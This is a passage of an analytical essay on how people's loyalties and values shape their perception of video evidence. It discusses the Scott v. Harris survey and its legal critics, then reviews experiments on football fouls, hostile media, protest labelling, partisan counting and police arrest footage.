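Ron and Linda differ by 26 points on whether Harris endangered the public and by 65 points on who was more at fault. Two in three Lindas think Harris put people at great risk of death, but most of them don't think this made him more at fault than the police or justified the ramming.

These are predictions about people at the ends of the range, and very few respondents can have matched Linda on every trait. Across the whole sample, all the characteristics together explained 4% of the variation in answers about the danger to the police, 6% for the danger to the public, and 14% for fault, the highest of the five. Someone who knew a respondent's race, income, party and values could therefore guess the answers only slightly better than someone who knew nothing about them. Ron's and Linda's predicted answers can still be far apart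 because, unlike most pairs of people, they differ on nearly every characteristic.

### What the survey leaves open

Everyone in the survey read the same facts and then watched the same tape, so the results can't show how much of the disagreement came from the tape. A respondent could decide from the written facts alone that a chase over speeding wasn't worth the danger, since she knew that the police had the number plate. If Kahan and colleagues had given another group only the written facts, they could have checked whether watching the tape reduced disagreement, increased it or made no difference.

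The researchers also did not assign anyone's attitudes, so they could not separate the effects of motives from those of experience. They attributed the divisions mainly to motives, but Black Americans are more likely to have had bad experiences with the police, or to know someone who has, and that alone could give them grounds to doubt that a chase was necessary. The researchers never asked respondents what they thought of the police, but inferred it from values, politics and race, which is much less direct than the questions on identification with the police that Sommers analysed.

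Another difficulty is that none of the five questions is strictly factual. Respondents did not have to say whether Harris ran a red light or forced a car onto the shoulder, the points on which Scalia and Stevens contradicted each other. The questions about danger come closest, but two people who saw the same overtaking could disagree about whether the risk was "great". To respond to the statement about the chase, people had to make a prediction, weigh risks and recommend an action all at once. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who discussed the paper in 43(B)log's *Recent reading* (2008), liked it partly because it challenges the line between fact and value, which she thinks courts constantly blur in false-advertising cases. That may be a useful lesson for lawyers, but because the questions mix fact and value, the survey is weak evidence that people with different attitudes saw different events.

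Kahan and colleagues caution that they did not predict how a trial would end, since real jurors would hear other evidence and deliberate before voting. The researchers also considered hindsight bias, because respondents knew about the crash before they judged the danger. They argued that this bias would have affected everyone, so it could not explain the differences between groups.

### Whether it asked the right legal question

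Kerr had worked on the case for Scott, and Kahan had represented local governments that urged the Court to rule for the deputy. In *"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe," And Whose Version*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr argued that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Scalia had ruled that an officer who ends a dangerous chase that threatens innocent bystanders does not violate the Fourth Amendment, even if he puts the driver at risk of death. Under that holding, a jury could at most decide whether the chase was dangerous. Most respondents thought it was, so Kerr concluded that Scalia had probably been right about reasonable jurors.

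The researchers answered that Scalia had justified the rule by claiming there was only one reasonable way to balance the risks. They wanted to find out whether ordinary people agreed, and they could not have evaluated the Court's test by only asking people to apply it. In the published article they also note that Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who both voted with the majority, did not think the decision set a fixed rule.

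In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on Scott v. Harris*, Kerr objected that judges, not juries, make the rules under the Fourth Amendment, and that most disputes about it arise when a judge has to decide whether to exclude evidence from a criminal trial. Lawsuits for damages seldom reach a jury either, because qualified immunity protects officers unless they violated clearly established law. He thought the researchers were really proposing a different Fourth Amendment that gave juries far more power, and that this had little to do with how people interpret a video.

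A third view is that Kerr describes the ruling correctly but the ruling was bad. According to *What Do Reasonable Jurors Get to Decide After Scott v. Harris?* (Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, 2008), the majority mentioned reasonable jurors only when it decided that Harris was dangerous. It then decided as matters of law, with very little explanation, who was more at fault and whether Scott was justified. Stevens thought a jury should decide the question of deadly force. Scalia replied in a footnote that, once a court has established the facts, that question is "a pure question of law".

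Kerr is more convincing about danger, since most people agreed with the Court on that question, even among those like Linda. The survey does more to undermine the Court's reasoning on fault and justification, where opinion was much more divided and the justices relied on their own judgement.

### Cognitive illiberalism

Kahan and colleagues accept that the result in Scott v. Harris may be defensible, but they object to the reason the Court gave. They call the mistake cognitive illiberalism, a failure to notice that our ideas of a good society may shape what we take to be plain facts about danger. People in a liberal society generally agree not to force their values on each other through the law. But if values shape what people perceive as dangerous, a court can favour one group's values while believing that it has only reported the facts.

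On this account, the justices in the majority had the usual bias blind spot. By calling the other view unreasonable, they told a recognisable section of the public that its understanding of the police didn't deserve a hearing. A jury trial would have given that view a hearing, even if Harris had lost.

Harris probably would have lost at trial. If a quarter of the public thinks the ramming was unjustified, as in the survey, a jury of twelve people picked at random has about a 97% chance of including at least one person who holds that view, but a 1% to 2% chance of having a majority who do. The case for a trial therefore rests on the idea that people in a minority can accept defeat more easily if someone who sees things as they do took part in the decision.

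Kahan and colleagues propose that a judge who is about to rule that no reasonable juror could disagree should first try to picture the people who would. If she can picture only a few eccentrics, she should go ahead. For example, if a man sues a shop over a fall and the security video shows that he tripped on his own shoelace, a few people might still blame the shop, but they wouldn't belong to any particular group. If the likely dissenters share a race, a political outlook or a way of life, the judge should let a jury decide or rule on a ground that doesn't require calling them unreasonable.

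"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?" suggests three reasons the Court could have given for the same result. It could have said that constitutional rules should be the same everywhere, and that leaving them to juries would produce inconsistent verdicts. It could have relied on its argument that drivers will flee more recklessly if doing so helps them escape. Or it could have left the matter to elected officials, who have reason to control police chases because chases endanger ordinary drivers and pedestrians as well as suspects. Hundreds of towns and cities had already restricted chases.

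Defenders of the Court can borrow the first two reasons, since Scalia's opinion contains a general rule and an argument about incentives. They can also argue that the legal test is whether a reasonable jury could find for a party, which is a higher bar than whether anyone would. The survey also weakens the researchers' description of the dissenters as a cohesive group. If all the measured characteristics explain at most 14% of the variation, many of the people who sided with Harris had little in common with Linda or Bernie, and many people like Linda sided with Scott. The proposed test would also have the awkward result of granting a trial when the minority has a recognisable identity but not when a minority of the same size is scattered.

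The weakest part of the Court's opinion is its claim that the tape settled the matter by itself. Scalia had to judge how much risk the police had created and how much blame Harris deserved, and he could not get either from the tape.

### How later courts have used the rule

The decision left lower courts with two rules, one about ending dangerous chases and a broader one about evidence that blatantly contradicts a party's story. They began to apply the broader rule almost immediately, and Kahan and colleagues cite two rulings from 2007. In Sharp v. Fisher, decided in July, a federal judge in Georgia ended the case based on a police video and, like the Supreme Court, posted the video online. In Green v. New Jersey State Police, decided in August, a federal appeals court used video to establish the facts but still refused to end the case in the officers' favour.

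Some appeals courts have since read the exception narrowly. In Witt v. West Virginia State Police (2011), the only footage was a silent recording from a patrol car, and the two sides disagreed about whether the officers had beaten a man who was not resisting. The court explained that judges can reject a plaintiff's account only if a video makes it unbelievable, not merely because the video gives some support to the officer's. This still leaves much to the judge, who decides whether the footage is clear enough.

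The Supreme Court returned to both rules in 2014. In Plumhoff v. Rickard, it relied on Scott v. Harris to rule for officers who had fired fifteen shots to end a chase at more than 100 miles per hour. The driver and his passenger died. In Tolan v. Cotton, which involved a police shooting with no video, it reversed a lower court for failing to credit the injured man's evidence. Courts therefore still have the ordinary duty to accept the other side's version when no recording contradicts it.

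A more recent case, Barnes v. Felix (2025), concerned how much of a recording counts. A Texas officer had jumped onto the door sill of a car as it pulled away and shot the driver. The lower courts considered only the two seconds or so before he fired. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges must consider everything relevant that led up to the shooting, which may include several minutes of video.

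Similar questions could arise in the lawsuits over Renee Good's death. If a court has to decide whether a Fourth Amendment claim can go to a jury, it may have to ask whether the footage blatantly contradicts the family's allegation that her car was turning away when the agent fired. A judge tries damages claims against the federal government itself without a jury, so one person would decide what the video shows.

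## Group loyalty experiments, from a football film to a protest video

None of the questions in the Scott survey had a plainly factual answer. Researchers who study group loyalty have asked more factual questions, such as how many fouls viewers saw, whether protesters blocked a doorway, or which of two hands moved faster. Some also assigned viewers to a side or controlled what viewers believed the recording showed.

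### Princeton against Dartmouth

On 23 November 1951, Princeton's football team beat Dartmouth's in a rough game. Dick Kazmaier, Princeton's star, left in the second quarter with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player left in the third with a broken leg. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. Princeton's student newspaper put most of the blame on Dartmouth. Dartmouth's paper replied that Princeton's coach wanted to stir up his own players when he accused Dartmouth of trying to injure Kazmaier.

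In *They Saw a Game* (1954), Albert Hastorf of Dartmouth and Hadley Cantril of Princeton report giving a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a week after a football game between the two schools. It offered two descriptions of the game, "clean and fair" and "rough and dirty". At Princeton, 93% chose "rough and dirty" and nobody chose "clean and fair". At Dartmouth, 42% chose "rough and dirty", while 39% wrote in instead that the game had been rough and fair.

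They then showed the same film of the game to 48 students from two Dartmouth fraternities and 49 from two Princeton clubs. While watching, the students marked on a form each rule infraction they saw and whether it was mild or flagrant, so their counts depended very little on memory.

| Viewers | Average infractions by Dartmouth | Average infractions by Princeton | Flagrant to mild, Dartmouth | Flagrant to mild, Princeton |
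|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The Dartmouth and Princeton students agreed almost exactly on how many infractions Princeton committed, but their counts for Dartmouth differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. Hastorf and Cantril gave no neutral count, so nobody can say which group was more accurate. The Princeton students' ratio of Dartmouth to Princeton infractions was closer to the ratio of penalty yards, but yards reflect how serious the offences were as well as how many there were.

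Later writers often describe the result as more symmetrical than it was. Dartmouth students counted the same number of infractions on each side and thought a larger share of their own team's were flagrant. On the questionnaire, only 2% of them said Princeton had started the rough play, while 36% said their own team had. Yet Vallone, Ross and Lepper write in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) that Dartmouth fans saw brutal provocations by Princeton and measured responses by their own team.

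Kahan writes on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, that the students in Hastorf and Cantril's study judged whether the referee had made the right calls, but the study didn't ask them that. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, say the finding was about who was to blame, and note that it is widely cited as evidence of unwitting distortion.

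Hastorf and Cantril also tell of a Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest who watched the film and couldn't find the infractions he had heard about. He wired the college to complain of "considerable cutting of important part" and asked for the missing piece by air mail. Rauner Library (2024), which holds Dartmouth's archives, writes that he insisted someone had cut the film, but he may have been joking, since he added that his group had splicing equipment.

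The two psychologists argued that no game existed "out there" for people to observe, because an occurrence becomes an event for someone only when it means something to him. On this view, it is misleading even to say that people have different attitudes to the same thing. But if the students at each college had watched a game of their own, it would be odd for them to agree so closely about Princeton's fouls. A simpler possibility is that the Princeton students watched Dartmouth's players more closely, or applied a stricter idea of a foul to them.

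### Newscasts that both sides thought hostile

Vallone and colleagues noticed that people with strong opinions often complain that even balanced news coverage is biased against them. In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Within a few weeks, the researchers had recruited 144 Stanford students, some from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, and recorded their sympathies. They then showed all the students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre.

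| | Pro-Israeli (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues suggested two explanations. Before watching, pro-Israeli students held Israel 22% responsible for the massacre on average, and pro-Arab students 57%. A programme that took a position in between would therefore seem unfair to both groups, even if they agreed on what it contained. Their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest that they may also have disagreed about the contents. When the researchers statistically adjusted for the differences in those estimates, the two groups still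 disagreed strongly about bias, so both explanations seem to contribute.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply see what they want to see. Partisans presumably wanted neutral viewers to side with them, yet each group predicted that the programmes would turn those viewers against it. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict also saw more bias against their side. This may be because they knew of more facts that the programmes left out, but knowledge and emotional involvement were so closely correlated that the study provides little evidence about which mattered more.

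The estimates of favourable references are also a weak measure of what students saw. Students made them from memory after half an hour of viewing, and each had to decide what counted as favourable. The researchers made no count of their own to compare them with. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but the researchers warn against treating the neutral students as the accurate ones.

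Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, now called the hostile media effect, on other topics. It has a much longer record of replication than the other findings in this section.

### Why studies of existing groups are not enough

Princeton and Dartmouth students differed in more than loyalty. In the questionnaire samples, 71% of Princeton students and 33% of Dartmouth students had attended the game, while a third of Dartmouth students and 2% of Princeton students had already seen a film of it. Each campus had also spent weeks reading its own newspaper's version. The *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, for example, reported that a Dartmouth player had deliberately kicked a Princeton man lying on his back. Anyone who had read this had reason to watch for Dartmouth fouls, whichever team they supported.

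Hastorf and Cantril checked some of the ways students at the two colleges might have differed. Having friends on the team, having played football and knowing the rules were about equally common at both, and none of them predicted students' answers to the other questions. Attending the game made little difference either. But Hastorf and Cantril couldn't rule out the effect of weeks of one-sided reading. The students in the Beirut study had also chosen their sides long beforehand, for reasons that probably included what they knew about the Middle East.

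Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning at random either what viewers believe they are watching or which side they belong to.

### One protest with two labels

*They Saw a Protest* (2012), by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, reports a label-switch experiment with about 200 American adults. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them from entering a building. The protesters said they had only chanted and made remarks to passers-by, without threatening anyone.

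Jurors had to apply a law that, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, forbids intentionally interfering with, obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who want to enter, leave or lawfully remain in a place. They watched a video of the protest, reported what they saw, and decided which side it supported.

The researchers told half of the jurors that the protesters were demonstrating against abortion outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that the protesters were students outside a campus recruitment centre, objecting to "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then excluded openly gay and lesbian people from the US military. Both groups watched the same video, except for edits that changed what the protest was about.

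Suitable footage was hard to find because people who protest against abortion seldom look like people who protest against military policy. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, Kahan explains that the team got lucky in the winter of 2009, when members of the Westboro Church, notorious for preaching against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew crowds of counter-demonstrators. The team cut scenes from 90 minutes of film, then checked with a group of judges and lawyers that viewers would believe the scenes showed either kind of protest.

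Kahan and colleagues classified the jurors by the two dimensions of cultural cognition, group and grid, which together give four worldviews. They expected hierarchical communitarians to sympathise with the anti-abortion protesters and egalitarian individualists with the critics of military policy. The table shows the share of jurors with each worldview who said the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

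| Worldview | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 |

Answers to other questions, such as whether the protesters "screamed in the face" of pedestrians, followed similar patterns. The researchers overstate some of the results, though. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, they write that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim of blocking at the recruitment centre, although 45% accepted it.

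### Why a reversal is stronger evidence than a gap

With the recruitment-centre label, 83% of hierarchical individualists reported blocking, compared with 35% of egalitarian communitarians. The hierarchical individualists might have disliked the cause, but they might also be stricter about any crowd near a doorway or use the word "blocking" more loosely. The clinic label helps to rule out these alternatives, since someone who is strict about crowds should be strict about both protests. With that label, the two groups were only six points apart.

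Egalitarian individualists reported blocking 37 points more often than hierarchical communitarians at the clinic, and 29 points less often at the recruitment centre. A fixed difference between the groups in eyesight, attentiveness or vocabulary could not produce gaps in opposite directions.

The reversal is also why the study had to measure the jurors' values. If the four worldviews are weighted equally, 58% of jurors reported blocking at the clinic and 59% at the recruitment centre. A researcher who looked only at those averages would have concluded that the label made no difference.

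If the worldviews were equally common, each percentage in the table rests on only about 25 people and could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, so either of the 21-point changes might be due to chance. The contrast between opposed worldviews is more reliable because it combines two changes in opposite directions. Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists moved apart by 66 points in total, about three and a half times the uncertainty in that figure.

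The reversal shows that viewers responded to the label according to their values, but not why. The label also gave them information, and viewers who had read about blockades of abortion clinics might reasonably have interpreted an unclear scene at a clinic as another blockade. But if everyone had held the same beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves, the label should have moved everyone in the same direction. Either their expectations or their sympathies must have differed by worldview.

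The task may also have encouraged jurors to give answers that helped their preferred side, regardless of what they saw. Who should win depended largely on whether the protesters had blocked or threatened anyone, so a juror who wanted the protesters to win had a motive to say they hadn't.

Kahan and colleagues see a serious problem for the US Constitution's protection of free speech. The government may not punish protesters because people hate their message, but it may stop them from threatening people or blocking a door. Jurors who see threats more readily when they hate the message would repeat the cognitive illiberalism that the researchers found in the Scott ruling.

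### A larger test without video

Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025, *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*) switched labels on a larger scale, in three experiments with 2,776 participants and preregistered analyses. Participants read about protests instead of watching one. They judged whether controversial actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable ways to protest, while the researchers varied who was protesting and for what cause.

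The researchers expected people to be more lenient towards protesters of their own class, race or gender, but found no consistent sign of this, and the protesters' cause mattered more. In experiments on workers' rights, defunding the police and abortion, progressive participants accepted more actions when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more lenient towards protesters who wanted to restrict abortion than towards those who didn't, but they found the actions equally unacceptable whether the protesters were for or against defunding the police.

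This supports the idea that a protest's cause changes how people judge it, though less evenly than in the 2012 study, where the judgments of all four worldview groups shifted. The support is only indirect, because acceptability is a value judgment and participants watched no recording.

### Teams assigned in a laboratory

Real loyalties come with years of experience, so some experimenters create new ones. In *Seeing is believing*, Molenberghs, Halász and colleagues (2013) had volunteers, all white men, estimate how many dots were on a screen. They told the volunteers that their estimates would determine whether they joined the red or the blue team, but assigned them at random.

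To build loyalty, each man put on a jacket in his team's colour and spent about five minutes racing a supposed opponent to press a button. The computer determined who won and normally gave each side half of the rounds.

Twenty-four volunteers then watched pairs of short clips, each showing a hand in a red or blue sleeve reaching for a button, and said which hand was faster. The movements lasted between 233 and 433 milliseconds, and the two in a pair differed by 0, 67, 133 or 200 milliseconds. The same clip showed a teammate to some volunteers and an opponent to others, so slight differences between the clips couldn't favour a volunteer's own side.

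On average, volunteers judged their own team's hand to be about 30 milliseconds faster than an identical movement by the other team, which is roughly one frame of video at 30 frames a second. When one hand was faster by 67 milliseconds, volunteers were right 74% of the time and favoured their own team. The bias disappeared when the difference was 200 milliseconds. Volunteers were then right 93% of the time and chose their own team in 50.3% of trials.

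This experiment avoids the main weakness of the football study because volunteers were assigned to teams at random. But they had to choose one hand even when the two were equally fast. Someone who couldn't tell them apart and guessed in favour of his own team would give the same answer as someone to whom his teammate's hand looked faster.

A second group of 24 did a similar task in a brain scanner, and the effect was weaker. When the movements were identical, they chose their own team 53.9% of the time. Only 13 of the 24 did so on more than half of the trials, and about half would do so by chance. Molenberghs and colleagues then focused on those 13, who had chosen their own team 60.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of team membership because the researchers selected these men for favouring their own team.

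### Counting errors, cars and masks

*Partisan Vision?* (Roush, Sood and Theodoridis, 2023) used simple counting tasks to test whether Americans' attachment to their political parties affects such judgements. It concluded that the effect is generally small, though a large one might be expected if loyalty affects them at all.

Researchers asked a nationally representative sample to count the errors in a short passage, and varied whether a Democrat or a Republican had supposedly written it. Democrats found an average of 9.7 errors when the supposed writer was a Democrat and 9.9 when it was a Republican. Republicans found 8.1 when the supposed writer was a Republican and 8.4 when it was a Democrat. When the researchers repeated the experiment on another online panel, the difference was 0.4 errors for Democrats and 0.7 for Republicans. In all four comparisons, people found fewer errors when they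 thought the writer belonged to their own party, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The second task used a photograph of a car park. A caption said it was taken outside either a Democratic or a Republican Party meeting, and people estimated how many cars were badly parked.

| Respondents | Average, Democratic meeting | Average, Republican meeting | Median, Democratic meeting | Median, Republican meeting |
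|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.1 | 8.7 | 5 | 6 |
| Republicans | 8.4 | 8.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Independents | 10.9 | 6.7 | 7 | 5 |

Democrats counted 43% more badly parked cars on average when they thought the drivers were Republicans, a gap too large to put down to chance. But their medians differed by only one car, so much of the gap came from people who gave very high numbers. Republicans' counts barely differed by either measure. Independents were harder on Democratic drivers than Republicans were. Roush and colleagues suggest that some of these independents may be Republicans who don't say so, but only about 60 independents saw each caption.

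In the last task, participants recruited online watched a ten-second video and estimated how many people in it were wearing masks. Democrats said 5.4 on average and Republicans 5.9, with medians of 4 and 5. The researchers capped extreme answers, one of which was 80,000. They had expected a large gap between the parties because masks had become a political issue. Everyone received the same description, so this was not a label-switch experiment, and party loyalty doesn't clearly predict who should count more masks.

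### When the effects were large and when they were small

These experiments differ in subject, date, participants and design, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what matters. The two groups of students in the football study differed by 1.2 standard deviations on Dartmouth's infractions. Changing the caption on the car park shifted Democrats' estimates by about 0.35 standard deviations, and changing the supposed writer shifted their error counts by about 0.05.

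Group loyalty seems to bias what viewers report only when the video is ambiguous. Molenberghs and colleagues found no bias when one hand was obviously faster, whereas viewers of a crowd outside a building have to guess whether a pedestrian who turned aside could have got through. But ambiguity isn't enough to produce a bias. When estimating the number of masks in one clip, the middle half of Democrats gave answers from 2 to 7 and the middle half of Republicans from 2 to 8, so people disagreed a great deal, but not much along party lines.

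Viewers also seem to need strong feelings about the subject. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 voters, and 66% thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% said it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed Carter and Reagan supporters particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate, and most no longer cared about the campaign, so the researchers turned to the Beirut massacre. Random teams can produce a bias without any moral stakes, but that bias was about one frame of film.

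The wording of a question can leave more or less room for judgement. Roush and colleagues found their largest gap when they asked about "poorly parked" cars, which requires a standard of good parking, and much smaller gaps when they asked for a count of masks or writing errors. Viewers also need a standard to decide what counts as an "infraction" or as "blocking". Two jurors who both saw a pedestrian walk around protesters might disagree about whether the protesters had blocked the pedestrian.

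Researchers could test how much the disagreement depends on the meaning of "blocked" by showing the protest video again and asking half the viewers whether the protesters blocked anyone, and the other half whether any pedestrian had to change direction. If the label given to the protest still reversed the answers to the second question, the disagreement would be much harder to attribute to that word.

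## Whether showing the video narrows disagreement

Everyone in the football, protest and Scott v. Harris studies watched the recording. Testing whether watching narrows disagreement also requires a group that learned about the same event another way. Sommers ran such an experiment with film of a fatal arrest, and in January 2026 the polling company YouGov ran a simpler one on the killing of Renee Good.

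### Three arrests on film

In Study One, Sommers surveyed 1,361 people who watched three arrests on video. In the first clip, a white man is rude to a white officer and ignores his instructions, and the officer restrains him by force. In the second, a Black man makes aggressive contact with two white officers, who struggle to handcuff him. In the third, a white officer questions a polite but disoriented Black man and leads him away without a struggle.

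She used regression to estimate how viewers' judgements varied with how strongly they identified with the police. Both were on seven-point scales, and higher judgement scores favoured the officer. The table gives the slope, which is the change in a judgement for each extra point of identification.

| Judgement | Resistant man | Aggressive man | Confused man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
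| Fairness | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

All nine slopes are statistically significant. Two viewers three points apart on identification would differ by about 0.4 points on the facts of the first arrest and by about 0.8 on whether the officer behaved properly overall. These effects are modest, and identification alone explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in factual judgements and 3% to 7% in overall judgements. Neither the order of the questions nor the background descriptions that the original researchers randomly assigned made a difference.

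Race added little once Sommers took identification into account. Black viewers judged the two clips of Black men less favourably to the police than other viewers with similar attitudes did, but only in three of six comparisons. This matters for the Scott survey, which recorded race but not attitudes to the police.

Each clip's combined score was based on six factual statements. In 16 of the 18 combinations of statement and clip, people who identified more with the police leaned further towards whichever side of the scale the average answer was on, even when that answer didn't help the police. For example, they agreed slightly more than other viewers that the officers had used force on the aggressive man, and that the confused man had complied. If loyalty had simply biased their accounts in the officers' favour, they should have agreed less than other viewers with both statements.

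People who identify with the police may have watched more carefully, or they may just have chosen stronger answers. Either would raise the combined score, because most of the average answers happened to favour the officers. Study One is therefore good evidence that attitudes predict what people report, but weaker evidence that people misreport plain facts to protect the police.

### One arrest in four versions

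In 2009 a deputy in Livingston, Louisiana, choked a motorist named Donel Stogner to death during an arrest. The sheriff's office released the dashboard footage, arguing that it showed the deputy following procedure. For Study Two, Sommers recruited 246 American adults through Mechanical Turk, measured their identification with the police, and gave each of them one of four versions of the arrest:

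- **Video.** A 49-second clip in which the deputy slams Stogner's head against the car and puts him in a chokehold. It ends while Stogner is still struggling, and Sommers told nobody that he died.
- **Opposed accounts.** Two first-person statements based on the clip. In one, the motorist says the officer attacked him out of nowhere. In the other, the officer says the man was hiding something in his fist and tried to swallow it.
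- **Neutral account.** A description by someone who had watched the clip without knowing the purpose of the research. Sommers used two such descriptions and gave each participant one of them, labelled as eyewitness testimony.
- **Officer's account.** The officer's statement alone, as a jury might hear it if the other person had died and nobody had filmed the arrest.

Afterwards, participants answered factual questions, such as whether the officer hit the citizen, and inferential ones, such as whether the citizen was probably armed. They also judged the officer's fairness and his conduct overall. The table shows the slope for identification in each version, with the result of the interaction test in the last column.

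| Judgement | Video | Opposed accounts | Neutral account | Officer's account | p-value for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Inferential | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Attitudes predicted every kind of judgement in every version, including the video. It is harder to tell whether they mattered less to people who watched than to people who read. The interaction test checks whether the four slopes in a row differ by more than chance would produce. If the slopes for the overall judgements were really identical, differences at least this large would appear about 11% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%, and none of the four rows quite meets that threshold.

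Sommers also compared the video with each written version separately, and two of the twelve comparisons were significant. Attitudes affected factual judgements less after the video than after the officer's account, and affected overall judgements less after the video than after the neutral account.

### What the interaction test leaves open

The test found no significant difference, but with about 60 people reading or watching each version, it could have missed a large one. Video may still limit the effect of attitudes better than text does.

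The slopes for factual judgements are the same to two decimal places after the video and after the opposed accounts. The estimated difference is zero, but its standard error is 0.11, so the true difference could plausibly be as much as 0.22 in either direction. Since the slope is only 0.16, the video might have removed the effect of attitudes altogether or more than doubled it.

To show that two versions are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If Sommers had set that limit at 0.05, she would have needed more than 4,500 people to cut the margin of error from 0.22 to about 0.05, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

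The direction of the estimates slightly favours video. The video slope was lower than the written version's in nine of the twelve comparisons, the same in one, and higher in two, by no more than 0.05. The nine lower slopes aren't independent evidence, though, because the same people made all four kinds of judgement. Sommers concluded that video is probably no worse than testimony, but left open whether it is better.

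Her design may have put video at a disadvantage in the comparison with text. The neutral descriptions came from people who had watched the recording in order to describe it, and one description quoted much of the dialogue. A passer-by on a dark road would probably have remembered less. The comparison also depends on which description people read. For fairness judgements, the slope was 0.70 among people who read one and 0.07 among people who read the other.

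The comparison most favorable to video has another weakness. Sommers added the group that read only the officer's account a few days after the others, so she didn't assign people to it at random. She found that leaving this group out didn't change her conclusions, but it made the video look slightly less useful.

### Who became more certain

Sommers also asked participants how confident they were that the officer had acted reasonably or unreasonably and how hard it would be to persuade them otherwise, then combined the answers into a measure of certitude. The interaction was clear on this measure (p = 0.004).

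Among people who identified strongly with the police (one standard deviation above the average), those who watched the video scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on certitude than those who read any of the written versions. Among people who identified weakly with the police, those who watched were, if anything, slightly less certain than those who read, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

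Sommers considered whether people who like the police might also dislike ambiguity, but that wouldn't explain why only the video made them surer. She worried that footage could make it harder to indict officers, because jurors sympathetic to the police would hold more firmly to their views. That is possible, but the measure doesn't record which verdict people were certain of, so someone who likes the police and is shocked by the chokehold would also score highly.

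Certainty also matters when a judge decides whether a case needs a jury, as in Scott v. Harris. People also tend to trust their own viewing. In *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, Jones, Crozier and Strange asked participants to imagine themselves, an average American or a police officer witnessing a crime in person or on film. Participants thought bias would affect the average American more than themselves, and they rated the officer as least biased when he had watched his own body-camera footage. Participants watched no film, so the study measures what people believe about bias, not how biased they are.

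### Footage with a false report beside it

People rarely see footage without hearing someone's version of it. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They used six minutes of real body-camera footage in which an officer tries to remove a drunk young man from a hotel and ends up beating him with a baton. In his written report, the officer claimed that the man had hit him first, which the footage doesn't show. The researchers added a claim that the man had a knife. All 43 people who were shown only the footage said he had no knife.

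In the first experiment, 408 people read the report, watched the footage, or did both in either order. They then answered six multiple-choice questions, each with an option that matched the false report but not the footage. The more people identified with the police, the more their recollections matched the report. Watching the footage did not stop people from drawing conclusions that fit the officer's false claims.

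Trust in the source could explain some of what looks like a failure to see what is on the screen. The report said the knife was in the man's pocket. A viewer who believes officers usually write honest reports might reasonably suppose, by ordinary Bayesian updating, that the camera missed it. Belief in the officer's claim that the man struck him is harder to defend this way, because a blow should be easier to see than a knife in a pocket.

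The camera angle can also change how much attitudes matter. Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *What do you see?*, showed 330 students a staged arrest filmed by a body camera, a bystander, a security camera or all three. Attitudes to the police affected how students interpreted the footage from some angles, but not from the body camera. One possible reason is that a camera on the officer's chest hardly shows him, so viewers see less of his behaviour to disagree about. But each angle had only about 80 viewers, so the study may have missed an effect for body cameras, just as Sommers may have missed an interaction.

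### The Good footage, offered to a random half

YouGov (2026) ran its experiment as part of a poll for The Economist on 16–19 January, less than two weeks after an ICE agent shot Renee Good. Before asking what had happened, it invited a randomly chosen half of the respondents to watch two brief videos of the shooting. The other half went straight to the questions. The table compares the two halves, first among all respondents and then only among those who had seen footage before the poll.

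| Answer | Everyone: not offered videos | Everyone: shown videos | Earlier viewers: not offered videos | Earlier viewers: shown videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Good did not follow orders | 27% | 47% | 32% | 44% |
| Republicans: Good did not threaten agents | 9% | 24% | 6% | 24% |
| Republicans: Good was not trying to run over the agent | 14% | 23% | 12% | 23% |
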